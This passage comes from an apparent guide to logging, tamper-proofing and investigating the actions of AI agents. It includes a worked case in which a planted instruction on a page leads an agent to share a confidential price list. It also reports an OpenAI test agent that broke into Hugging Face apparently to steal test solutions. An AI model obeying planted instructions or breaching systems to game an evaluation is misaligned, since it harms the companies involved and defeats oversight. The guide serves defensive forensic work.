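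Microsoft keeps many records for 180 days by default, which is one to four days short of six months. A deployer would need to export these records or set a longer period. OpenAI's 30-day retention period is far too short without an export.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the European Union's amended text, the duties apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

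Financial institutions whose internal governance falls under EU financial services law must keep an AI system's logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. A bank should therefore check the retention period for that documentation, which may be much longer than six months.

EPC Group, a consulting firm, cites six-year retention requirements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and a US rule for securities brokers. The HIPAA requirement covers documentation, and whether a particular agent's log counts as documentation is a question for a lawyer. If it does, the vendor may not keep its copy long enough. For example, Anthropic stores transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for only 30 days for customers who have turned on its HIPAA settings.

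The law can also set a maximum retention period. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other laws, in particular data protection law, provide otherwise. Agent logs contain employees' names and IP addresses, and transcripts may contain customers' details, so a company in the EU needs a reason for the period it chooses. A written estimate of how long the company takes to discover incidents is a much stronger reason than the possibility of needing the logs someday.

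## Protecting the log from alteration and from leaks

People may try to edit an audit log to hide what an agent did, or read it to learn a company's secrets. The defenses against these two threats conflict, because giving several parties copies that nobody can delete makes the log stronger evidence but also gives it more places to leak from.

### Append-only storage and separate duties

Append-only storage accepts new events but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Many cloud services sell it as write-once storage, where even an administrator can't delete a file before its expiry date. A customer can keep its exported log in this storage but can't impose the same rule on the vendor's copy.

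The people who run the agents shouldn't also control the log. If one administrator does both, an intruder who steals that administrator's password gains control of both. The exported log should therefore be in a separate account that another team manages, such as internal audit. The program that collects events needs permission to add them but not to delete them, and agents need no access at all. Otherwise, an agent with broad rights over the company's cloud storage could delete the log just to free up space.

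*Auditable Agents* ranks log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking is useful for comparing products, but a log at a higher level doesn't always have the protection of the lower ones. An administrator can delete a hash-chained file, hashes included, from an ordinary disk, but not a plain text file from write-once storage. A signature lets outsiders check which key signed an event, but anyone who steals the key can sign false events.

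### A chain of five events

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody has published a way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a common function. In a hash chain, the hash of each event also depends on the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is event number *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h₀* is an agreed starting value. Suppose a log contains five events from a sales agent, and someone later changes "an outside address" in the third event to "a colleague". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

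| Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the customer list | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 2. Agent creates a spreadsheet | 27be | 27be |
| 3. Agent emails the spreadsheet to an outside address | e05d | 6a18 |
| 4. Agent deletes the spreadsheet | 51f7 | c392 |
| 5. Agent edits a project page | b8a0 | 04dd |

If the attacker changes only the text, event 3 no longer matches its stored hash, e05d. Replacing e05d with 6a18 fixes event 3 but breaks event 4, whose hash depends on e05d. The attacker therefore has to replace the last three hashes, which takes a fraction of a second because the formula is public and requires no password. The resulting chain is consistent and ends in 04dd.

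Only someone who saved b8a0 before the change can tell that the log was altered. The company therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach, for example by emailing it to an outside auditor every hour. An attacker can still alter events written since the last email. The saved hash also reveals deletions from the end of the log, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the first three events still form a valid chain if an attacker deletes events 4 and 5.

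A hash chain can't reveal that an event was never logged. If the platform doesn't log the email, the other four events still get correct hashes. Numbering the events doesn't help, because the software numbers only the events it logs.

An intruder may also take over the machine that writes the log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in a 1997 report that introduced the term *forward integrity*. The logging software protects each period's events with a secret key, then derives the next key from it with a one-way function and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds Wednesday's key but can't calculate Tuesday's, so any forgery of Tuesday's events will fail a check. Whoever checks the log keeps the first key somewhere safe and can derive the others from it.

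The intruder can still write false events from Wednesday on. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own system, which can protect only events written before a break-in.

A customer that exports SaaS logs should chain events in the order it receives them, because otherwise a late event would force it to recalculate every later hash. A difference between the customer's copy and the vendor's log doesn't prove tampering. For example, Anthropic removed file names from old events in September 2026, so copies of the same event fetched before and after the change had different hashes.

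### What protection costs

*Auditable Agents* scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The paper argues that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan didn't test the projects' logs.

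*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found no logging in three of the four open-source agents it examined and only partial logging in the fourth. Neither study covers agents built into commercial SaaS platforms, which may be better or worse.

*Auditable Agents* also reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A session with 50 tool calls would be about 0.4 seconds slower, which is too little to notice next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

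The Aegis record includes refused calls. If an agent tries to email a customer list, is blocked, then rewords the message and gets approval, a log of completed actions would show only the approved email. The Aegis record would also show the blocked attempt.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. At that rate, 300,000 calls a day would produce 3,600 false alarms. A company can put such a program in front of agents it runs itself, but not inside a vendor's built-in agent.

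The third experiment in *Auditable Agents* tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. Its method slightly changes how each agent chooses words, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

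The method must be set up before the text is written, so investigators can't apply it afterward. It identifies who wrote a text but not who deleted a page, and it can't repair an altered log. The same research group built the tools in all three experiments and hasn't yet fully audited a working system.

Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their Agent Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. These times are far below the 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis because they don't include checking a policy or sending the call to another program. Most of the tests used simulated agent activity.

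The recorder groups events into batches of 100 and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, a pyramid of hashes with a single hash at the top. Proving that an event belongs to a batch takes only about seven other hashes, so a company can show a regulator one event without revealing the other 99. In a step called anchoring, the recorder then links the top hash to the previous batch's and publishes it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

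The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and checked which layers of protection detected it:

| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different logs to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

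The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The 90% detection rate is also a best case, because the chain would never detect changes by an attacker who recalculated all the later hashes, as in the five-event example.

### Anchoring a log that the vendor writes

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At 300,000 events a day, that is about $2,500 a year on the low-cost network or $7.5 million on Ethereum. Anchoring events in batches of 1,000 would cut the $2,500 to about $250, but events would go unanchored for up to five minutes instead of about 30 seconds.

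The cheaper option is affordable, but an anchor proves only that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. If the SaaS vendor logged the wrong actor, the anchor preserves the mistake. It also doesn't prove that the event came from the vendor, because the customer could have altered the event before anchoring it. The vendor would have to sign each event to rule that out.

Anchoring is more useful when the vendor does it, because customers and regulators can then check that they all received the same log. It also makes sense when agents from two companies work together and neither company would accept the other's records in a dispute. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. They add that two parties who can agree on a timestamping service may find it cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They didn't test their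 system against these alternatives.

Most SaaS customers should start with write-once storage in a separate account and send the log's latest hash to an outside auditor. A blockchain adds little protection if the main danger is an administrator who edits the company's own copy.

### What a transcript gives away

Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's messages can include sensitive data that was never meant to appear in its answer. Suppose a customer asks a support agent when a parcel will arrive, and the agent looks up the customer's record and answers "Thursday". The lookup may have returned the whole record, including the address, phone number and past complaints, and the transcript would then contain all of it.

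Transcripts also combine information that a company normally keeps separate. An employee might ask an agent to read a contract, a salary table and a colleague's messages. Each source has its own permissions, but anyone who can open the transcript can read text from all three.

Agents can also leak information in screenshots. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents left more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A filter that searches only text won't find a password in a screenshot.

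### The Warp breach

Warp makes software in which developers direct AI agents that write and test code. *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Warp discovered on October 23, 2026, that attackers had exploited one of its vendors. The breach exposed users' telemetry and agent traces, the records of what agents did and decided. Warp's customers may not have known that this vendor could access their data.

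Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, described an "active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure" in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026). He said Warp detected the attack within hours and roughly 1% of users may have been affected. Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people. Warp notified the users it had identified, informed law enforcement and brought in the security company CrowdStrike.

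Warp hasn't named the vendor or the flaw. It also hasn't disclosed whether the traces contained source code, prompts or credentials, so a customer can't tell from the announcement whether to replace its keys. The safe course is to replace any key that an agent could have read. Lloyd attributed the attack to a group of cooperating AI agents but, as Antipov notes, hasn't published technical evidence for this.

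Warp said in an earlier version of its documentation that it redacts secrets in all AI interactions. If that worked, the traces may contain few passwords, but they could still contain source code or business plans.

Warp could still have held records of users who had turned off its telemetry, because it stores cloud conversations and agent runs separately from telemetry. Companies on its enterprise plan can keep transcripts, prompt attachments and uploaded files in their own storage, but they have to set this up for each type of data, and Warp stores any type they leave out. Running the agents' commands on a company's own servers doesn't change where Warp stores these records.

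A company should ask every agent vendor which other companies receive transcripts and how long each keeps them. *Agent Decision Logs Are Now an Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) recommends contracts that require those companies to delete data on request and report breaches quickly.

### Redaction before storage

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text. It works best in the agent's own software, before the record reaches a SIEM, a backup or another vendor. Anyone redacting later has to find every copy, and the change alters the text used to compute the hashes, so a legitimate redaction looks like tampering.

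Filters can easily find many API keys because they start with a recognizable prefix, but a password in an ordinary sentence is much harder to find. Suppose one in 1,000 events contains a secret and a filter catches 99% of the secrets. With 300,000 events a day, three secrets still reach the log every day, or about 1,100 a year. The company therefore has to protect even a redacted log as if it contained passwords.

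Logs are often more useful if the filter replaces each name with the same label every time. If "Anna Keller" always becomes "person-7f3a", an investigator can see that an agent opened the same customer's record 40 times without learning the customer's name. The filter should use a secret key to create the labels. Without one, anyone with a list of customers could run the names through the same function and match the results.

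Too much redaction can make the log useless for checking an agent's compliance. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a rule depends on a field that's missing from all the relevant records, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. Suppose a company forbids agents to email customer data outside the company. If the filter removes the whole recipient address, the log can't show whether an agent broke the rule. Keeping the domain, such as "example.com", is usually enough to check the rule and reveals less about the recipient. Before turning on a filter, a company should list the rules it wants to check and make sure the filter keeps the fields needed to check them.

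### Separate stores and access rules

Metadata and content should go into separate stores because different people need them. An analyst looking for unusual activity can usually work with the time, agent, action and object, and needs the transcript only after finding something suspicious.

Storing content separately also lets a company delete it without breaking the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain only short records that contain metadata and a hash of the content. They encrypt the content and store it elsewhere, so the chain remains valid after the content is deleted. However, an attacker can recover a short text from its hash by trying every possibility. A computer can try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in minutes. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores the value with the content and deletes both together.

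Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events gets three keys and can't read the rest. The system derives each event's key from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. Deleting an event's key doesn't permanently erase the event, because the system can derive the key again. A company that has to erase one person's data should delete every copy of the encrypted content.

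Access rules could look like this:

| Who | Metadata | Transcripts | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators who run agents | Their own agents | None | None |
| Security analysts | All | One session at a time, with a case number and a colleague's approval | None |
| Program that collects events | Can add, can't read | Can add, can't read | None |
| Administrators of the log store | None | Encrypted files only | Expiry dates, with a second person's approval |

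Approval for each session slows down an urgent investigation, so analysts need an emergency option that opens transcripts immediately and alerts a supervisor.

If the analyst uses an AI agent to read transcripts, it may encounter the same planted instruction that misled the original agent. Surapani and colleagues describe this danger in an email inbox, where an agent looks for information but may also find an attacker's instructions. An agent that reviews transcripts should therefore have no tools for sending messages or changing records.

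The company should also log who reads the log. Otherwise, an employee could look through a colleague's prompts out of curiosity, or an intruder could copy every transcript, without anyone noticing. Each entry should include the reader, the session and the case number, but no text from the transcript, so that this record doesn't become a second store of secrets. Someone outside the security team should review it, because it tracks that team's own analysts. A useful alert would go off when an analyst opens many sessions from the same employee under a single case number.

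### The argument over short retention

Attackers can't steal transcripts that a company has already deleted. In the earlier storage example, a breach would expose 360 GB of transcripts if the company keeps them for 30 days and 4.4 TB if it keeps them for a year. Employees also tell agents things they wouldn't put in a report, such as a health problem or a complaint about a manager, and the longer the company keeps these conversations, the more tempting it is to use them to monitor staff. Trent therefore recommends the shortest practical retention and rejects keeping full traces indefinitely for analytics and debugging.

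An investigator would reply that nobody knows in advance which transcript will matter. In the earlier example of customer data sent to the wrong partner, the company learned of the mistake after 238 days, long after a 30-day limit would have removed the request that started it. Deletion can also hurt the employees it is meant to protect. If an agent misread a request and deleted 400 customer records, the transcript may be the employee's only proof of what they asked for. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's actions afterward, which is difficult without the original request.

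*Auditable Agents* suggests selective recording and redaction as ways to reduce the conflict, but acknowledges that it hasn't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Until someone does, a sensible compromise is for the company to base how long it keeps each transcript on what the agent did. It could delete most transcripts after 30 days but keep for a year those in which an agent sent data outside the company, deleted records or changed permissions. It can sort them automatically using only the metadata.

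If 5% of transcripts fall into the second group and are of average size, the company stores the equivalent of about 47 days of transcripts instead of 365. It would still lose the transcript of a harmful session whose metadata looked harmless, such as one in which an agent copied a wrong price into a quote. When someone suspects an incident, the company should immediately suspend deletion of transcripts for the agents and employees involved, because a 30-day limit leaves little time to decide which transcripts matter.

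## Reconstructing what an agent did

An investigation usually begins with a result nobody expected, such as a missing customer record or a partner who can open a confidential page. The investigator works backward from there to the action, the credential behind it and, if the records allow, the reason. Some of those records expire within days, so the order of the work matters:

1. Preserve the records.
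2. Fix the time window.
3. List the identities and tokens involved.
4. Join the records from different systems.
5. Build the timeline.
6. Bound the damage.
7. State what the records can't show.

The investigator should first preserve the data that expires soonest, such as GitHub's session data, which is available on demand for only 48 hours. The investigator should export the whole log for the period, not just the suspected agent's events, because an early filter may exclude events that later turn out to matter. Revoking the agent's token stops further damage and can be done as soon as someone has recorded the token's identifier and scope. Deleting the agent can wait, since its instructions and transcripts may disappear with it.

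The time window should start when the agent could first have acted, usually when someone approved its connection, and end when every token has stopped working. That may be later than the revocation, because a token obtained through an exchange can stay valid longer than the original. A few weeks of earlier activity help show what is normal for this agent.

The list of identities includes the employee, the agent, any service account or API key the agent used, and any other agent it passed work to. The list tends to grow. For example, if the agent read a page containing a password, the account behind that password belongs on the list too, and someone has to preserve its logs.

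### A worked timeline

Suppose that on Thursday a partner tells a company that it can open the company's price list. The workspace's audit log shows that the price list became visible to an outside address on Tuesday. The log lists Dana, an employee, as the actor, but she says she never shared the page. She did use an outside agent on Tuesday afternoon. The investigator collects eight events from the workspace, the agent's transcript and the identity provider, which handles the company's sign-ins and issues the agent's tokens.

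| Event | Source | Recorded time | Corrected time | What happened | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity provider | 14:01:03 | 14:01:03 | The agent receives a token to read, edit and share pages for Dana | Token 81c |
| 2 | Transcript | 14:01:06 | 14:01:06 | Dana asks for a summary of the partner's feedback | Session 204 |
| 3 | Transcript | 14:01:15 | 14:01:15 | The agent calls the tool that reads "Partner feedback" and has the reply by 14:01:17 | Session 204 |
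| 4 | Workspace | 14:02:52 | About 14:01:16 | A program reads "Partner feedback" | Token 81c |
| 5 | Transcript | 14:01:43 | 14:01:43 | The agent calls the tool that shares "Price list" | Session 204 |
| 6 | Workspace | 14:03:19 | About 14:01:43 | "Price list" becomes visible to an outside address | Token 81c |
| 7 | Identity provider | 14:02:05 | 14:02:05 | Dana signs in to the workspace in a browser, for the first time that day | Dana's account |
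| 8 | Workspace | 14:21:40 | About 14:20:04 | The outside address opens "Price list" | Guest account |

The session ID links the entries in the transcript. The session record also includes the identifier of the token the agent used, 81c, which appears in the other two logs. The identifier is enough to link the session to those logs, and logging the token itself would let anyone who read the log act as the agent.

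Real products offer similar links. Microsoft gives each conversation in its Azure agent's log a `ThreadId` and each request within it a `TraceId`. A `CallId` pairs the start of a tool call with its end. Microsoft also supplies a query that lists everything the agent did in one conversation, in order. As written, the query covers only the past seven days, so an investigator has to change the date range to find records of an older incident.

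The workspace's clock in this example is about a minute and a half fast. The investigator can measure the difference from any action that appears in both logs. If the agent sends a call at time *s*, receives the reply at time *r*, and the workspace logs the action at time *w*, then the workspace's clock is ahead by between *w* − *r* and *w* − *s*. Events 3 and 4 give a difference of 95 to 97 seconds, and the table uses 96. This assumes that the workspace records when the action happened, not when it wrote the event to the log, which may be later. The identity provider's clock needs no correction because it agrees with the agent's to within a second. The agent requested its token at 14:01:02 and received it at 14:01:04, and the identity provider recorded 14:01:03.

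Without the correction, a SIEM that sorts events by recorded time would put Dana's browser sign-in at 14:02:05 before the sharing at 14:03:19, making it look as if she had signed in and shared the page by hand. The corrected times put the sharing about 20 seconds before her sign-in. The token identifier also points to the agent, but on a platform that logs only the employee's name, the corrected times might be the best evidence Dana has.

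The identity provider's log shows that the agent could share pages from 14:01:03 onward. The transcript shows that it tried to share this page, and the workspace's log shows that it succeeded. Sharing the page made disclosure possible, and event 8 shows that it happened. None of the eight events, as listed, explains why the agent shared the page.

### Request, mistake or planted instruction

To find the reason, the investigator reads the text behind events 2 and 3. Dana asked only for a summary. The "Partner feedback" page contains a sentence telling any AI assistant that summarizes the page to share the price list with a certain outside address. That leaves three explanations to compare:

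| Explanation | What the transcript would contain | What happens if the agent repeats the task without that sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asked for it | A request to share the page, in her messages or in instructions she saved earlier | It still shares the page |
| The agent made a mistake | No instruction to share the page, from anyone | It may share the page again, perhaps only sometimes |
| The page redirected the agent | An instruction in something the agent read before it acted | It stops sharing the page |

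The address is a strong clue because it appears in the planted sentence and in the agent's sharing call, but nowhere in Dana's messages. The investigator should still check the agent's saved memory and any standing instructions, which may not appear in this session's transcript. There may also be more than one cause. If Dana had written "make sure the partner has everything they need", the agent might have followed the planted sentence and also read too much into a real request.

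A planted instruction in the transcript doesn't prove that the agent followed it. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 agent runs and labeled the main cause of one action or refusal in each. In some runs, the agent had read an injected instruction, ignored it and continued with the user's request, so the correct label was the user's request.

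The researchers also tested two ways of finding the cause automatically. One removes each earlier item in turn, such as a message or a tool result, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same action. The other adds the items in order and finds the one that raises the likelihood most. For unsafe actions, removal ranked the labeled cause first in about 60% of runs from two of the benchmark's three sources, while addition did so in 35% and 31%. For ordinary actions that served the user's task, addition did better, at 62% compared with 37% for removal. Removal can also miss an instruction that appears on two pages, because removing either copy changes little.

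Both methods need the model's probabilities for each word, which vendors of hosted models often don't provide. A company can get a rougher answer by repeating the session in a test workspace with invented data. Suppose the agent shares the page in 14 of 20 runs (70%) with the planted sentence and in none of 20 without it. The formula used earlier to test whether a log is complete then puts the true rate without the sentence below 14%, with 95% confidence, so the planted sentence is clearly the main cause. The repeated runs have to use the same model version and settings as the original session, but the vendor may already have replaced the model.

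The records confirm that one outsider opened one page, which is the minimum damage. The maximum is everything the token could reach while it was valid. The investigator narrows this range by listing every event under token 81c, then every other agent that read "Partner feedback", since the sentence may have misled those agents too. The partner could have opened the page at any time until Thursday, so the company should also look for later views and downloads.

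The final report could then state that the agent used Dana's access to share the price list, that she hadn't asked for this in the session, and that a planted instruction was the likely cause. It should also state that the logs don't show whether the outsider copied the prices. The page's history may show which account added the instruction, but not necessarily who was using that account.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

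Intruders often try to delete the traces of what they did. Thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, according to the Google advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but the logs survived.

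Google told customers where to look:

- Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs, for unusual activity by the account through which Drift connected
- Authentication activity from the Drift application
- `UniqueQuery` events, which log the queries that someone ran

It also advised customers to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the thieves ran. Customers therefore needed Salesforce's help to get the most detailed evidence, even though the data was their own.

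Drift's account had a legitimate reason to query Salesforce, so its name in the log wasn't suspicious. Google published the internet addresses and program names that the thieves had used, which customers could compare with their logs. The name `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0` is distinctive, but a match on `python-requests/2.32.4` alone proves little because it is the default name of a very common programming library.

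The exact queries help investigators work out the most data that thieves could have taken. One query that Google published could return the names, email addresses and phone numbers of at most 20 active users. Another could return up to 10,000 support cases. Support cases can contain passwords and keys that customers have pasted into them, and Google believed the thieves mainly wanted such credentials. Customers had to search their own cases for secrets, replace any they found, and check whether someone had already used them elsewhere.

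The scope also grew during the investigation. Salesloft first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that had listed all of Drift's tokens at the start would already have known which other systems to check.

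### Hugging Face's log analysis

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the agent's actions contained more than 17,000 events. The company used its own AI agents to analyze the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

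Hugging Face first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. The advice applies to smaller investigations too, since a transcript with a planted instruction or malicious code may trigger the same filters.

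Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a more detailed timeline that Hugging Face published later. The timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face was able to recover, about 17,600 between July 9 and July 13, sorted into about 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from logs the agent left on another company's server, which it had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them to its own platform logs. As with Dana's agent, the recovered logs showed what the agent tried to do, and the platform logs helped to show what effect it had.

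When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know which model was behind it. The answer came from OpenAI's investigation of an agent it had been testing. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during that investigation. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

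The agent's purpose was harder to establish than its actions. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions. The main evidence is that the only customer content it accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to such tests. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The records fit this explanation well, but it is still an inference, and Hugging Face presents it as one.

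Early reports that a single agent had acted over one weekend turned out to be wrong. The news site breached.company, which corrected its own coverage, compared four accounts published between July 21 and August 26, including one by the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research. The four accounts agreed on the forensic evidence and contradicted the early reports. An investigator should therefore date each conclusion and list the records behind it, so that readers can tell which conclusions new evidence affects.

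### How often models find the right step

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give an error rate for its AI analysis, and a wrong timeline can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers have tested models on the related task of reading the log of a failed agent run and identifying which agent and step caused the failure. Most of these failures are wrong answers or unfinished tasks, not security incidents.

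*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled the decisive step in each failure, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

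GPT-4o identified the agent that caused a failure in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was 14.2%, compared with about 12% for guessing. When it read the whole log at once, it found the step less often than guessing would have. Its answers were more useful in aggregate, since on the logs from one system each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though many individual answers were wrong.

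GPT-4o is now an old model, and Who&When's logs contain only the agents' outputs, not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs and settings. With these records, an AI analyst identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the analyst rerun the system from a suspected step raised the step score to 33.3%.

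An audit log with only metadata may be almost useless for reconstructing what an agent did. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated 312 runs in which an agent had to update a particular record. In 216 of them, a component chose the wrong record early, and later components updated it without any error. Five models read several versions of each log. With only metadata, the models noticed nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With full logs, they found it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the agents' decisions, no model found the origin of any failure.

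Some models also named a cause when the evidence was insufficient to identify one. Zhu and Pu made pairs of logs that looked identical to the model but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these logs were otherwise detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. When told to rule out other explanations before answering, GPT-5.5 named a single cause in 38.9% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in none, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still did so every time. An investigator can test a model on a few cases with insufficient evidence before relying on it in a real one.

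Long runs are even harder to reconstruct. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps between the original error and the end of the run. The best method found the right step in 24.1% of cases and the responsible agent in 51.1%. Always blaming the agent most often at fault in that kind of task would have identified the responsible agent in 40.3% of cases. When two human annotators labeled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and experts settled the rest through discussion.

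A method's performance on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that found the right step in 29.1% of the harder Who&When cases, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. The FALAT method scored 2.8% on LongRCA Bench, where it was run with a different model.

A tool for finding faulty steps can also score well for the wrong reason. Who&When Pro is a larger successor to Who&When, with 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in 311 of these runs, all from one system, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and two newer models scored 56% to 59%. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers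 added harmless reasoning after the error. A company that buys such a tool should therefore test it on its own past incidents.

Researchers also differ on which agent to hold responsible for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a price and a second agent, which is supposed to check prices, fails to catch it. Who&When assigns responsibility to the first agent, because correcting its step would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant assigns it to the second, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. A company should choose a definition before it gives a model the logs, or it may mistake a difference in definitions for an error.

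For now, a model is most useful for suggesting where an investigator should start reading. In the LongRCA tests, the best method chose a step within five steps of the correct one in 37.4% of cases. The model should cite the events behind each claim, and the investigator should check those events in the original log.

### "No evidence of access"

After an incident, companies often say they found no evidence of access to certain data. This can mean that they searched complete logs and found nothing, or that they had no logs to search. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same distinction, noting that data can leave a system even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk extraction.

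The value of an empty search depends on how likely it was to find the access if there had been any. Call this probability *c*, and let *p* be the probability of access before the search. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder read a customer file. If the search had a 95% chance of finding such a read, an empty result lowers the chance that it happened to about 2%. If the platform logs only half of all reads, the chance is still about 18%. If the platform doesn't log reads, or the log entries have expired, the chance stays at 30%, however carefully the investigator searched. The investigator could accurately report "no evidence of access" in all three cases, but only the first search gives good evidence that the intruder didn't read the file.

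Customers can rarely estimate *c* for a log that the vendor keeps. Cypress, which sells software testing tools, faced this problem after an attacker queried some of its data in Metabase, a hosted analytics service, on July 31, 2026. Cypress learned of the attack on August 6, when Metabase notified it and supplied logs of the activity (Cypress, 2026). Cypress could audit its own systems, but it depended on Metabase's records to learn what had happened inside Metabase.

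Cypress then reported "no evidence of ongoing unauthorized access" to its systems, but said in the same notice that the attacker had earlier been able to reach business and account data, and in some cases tokens. Cypress also hired an outside forensic firm to review the incident.

If an attacker used one of the tokens to open a customer's code repository, neither Cypress nor Metabase would have a record of it. Cypress therefore told customers to search their own code hosts' access logs for the period from July 31 until they had replaced their tokens. If a customer's code host had already deleted those events, or had never recorded reads, the logs would show no such access whether or not it had happened.

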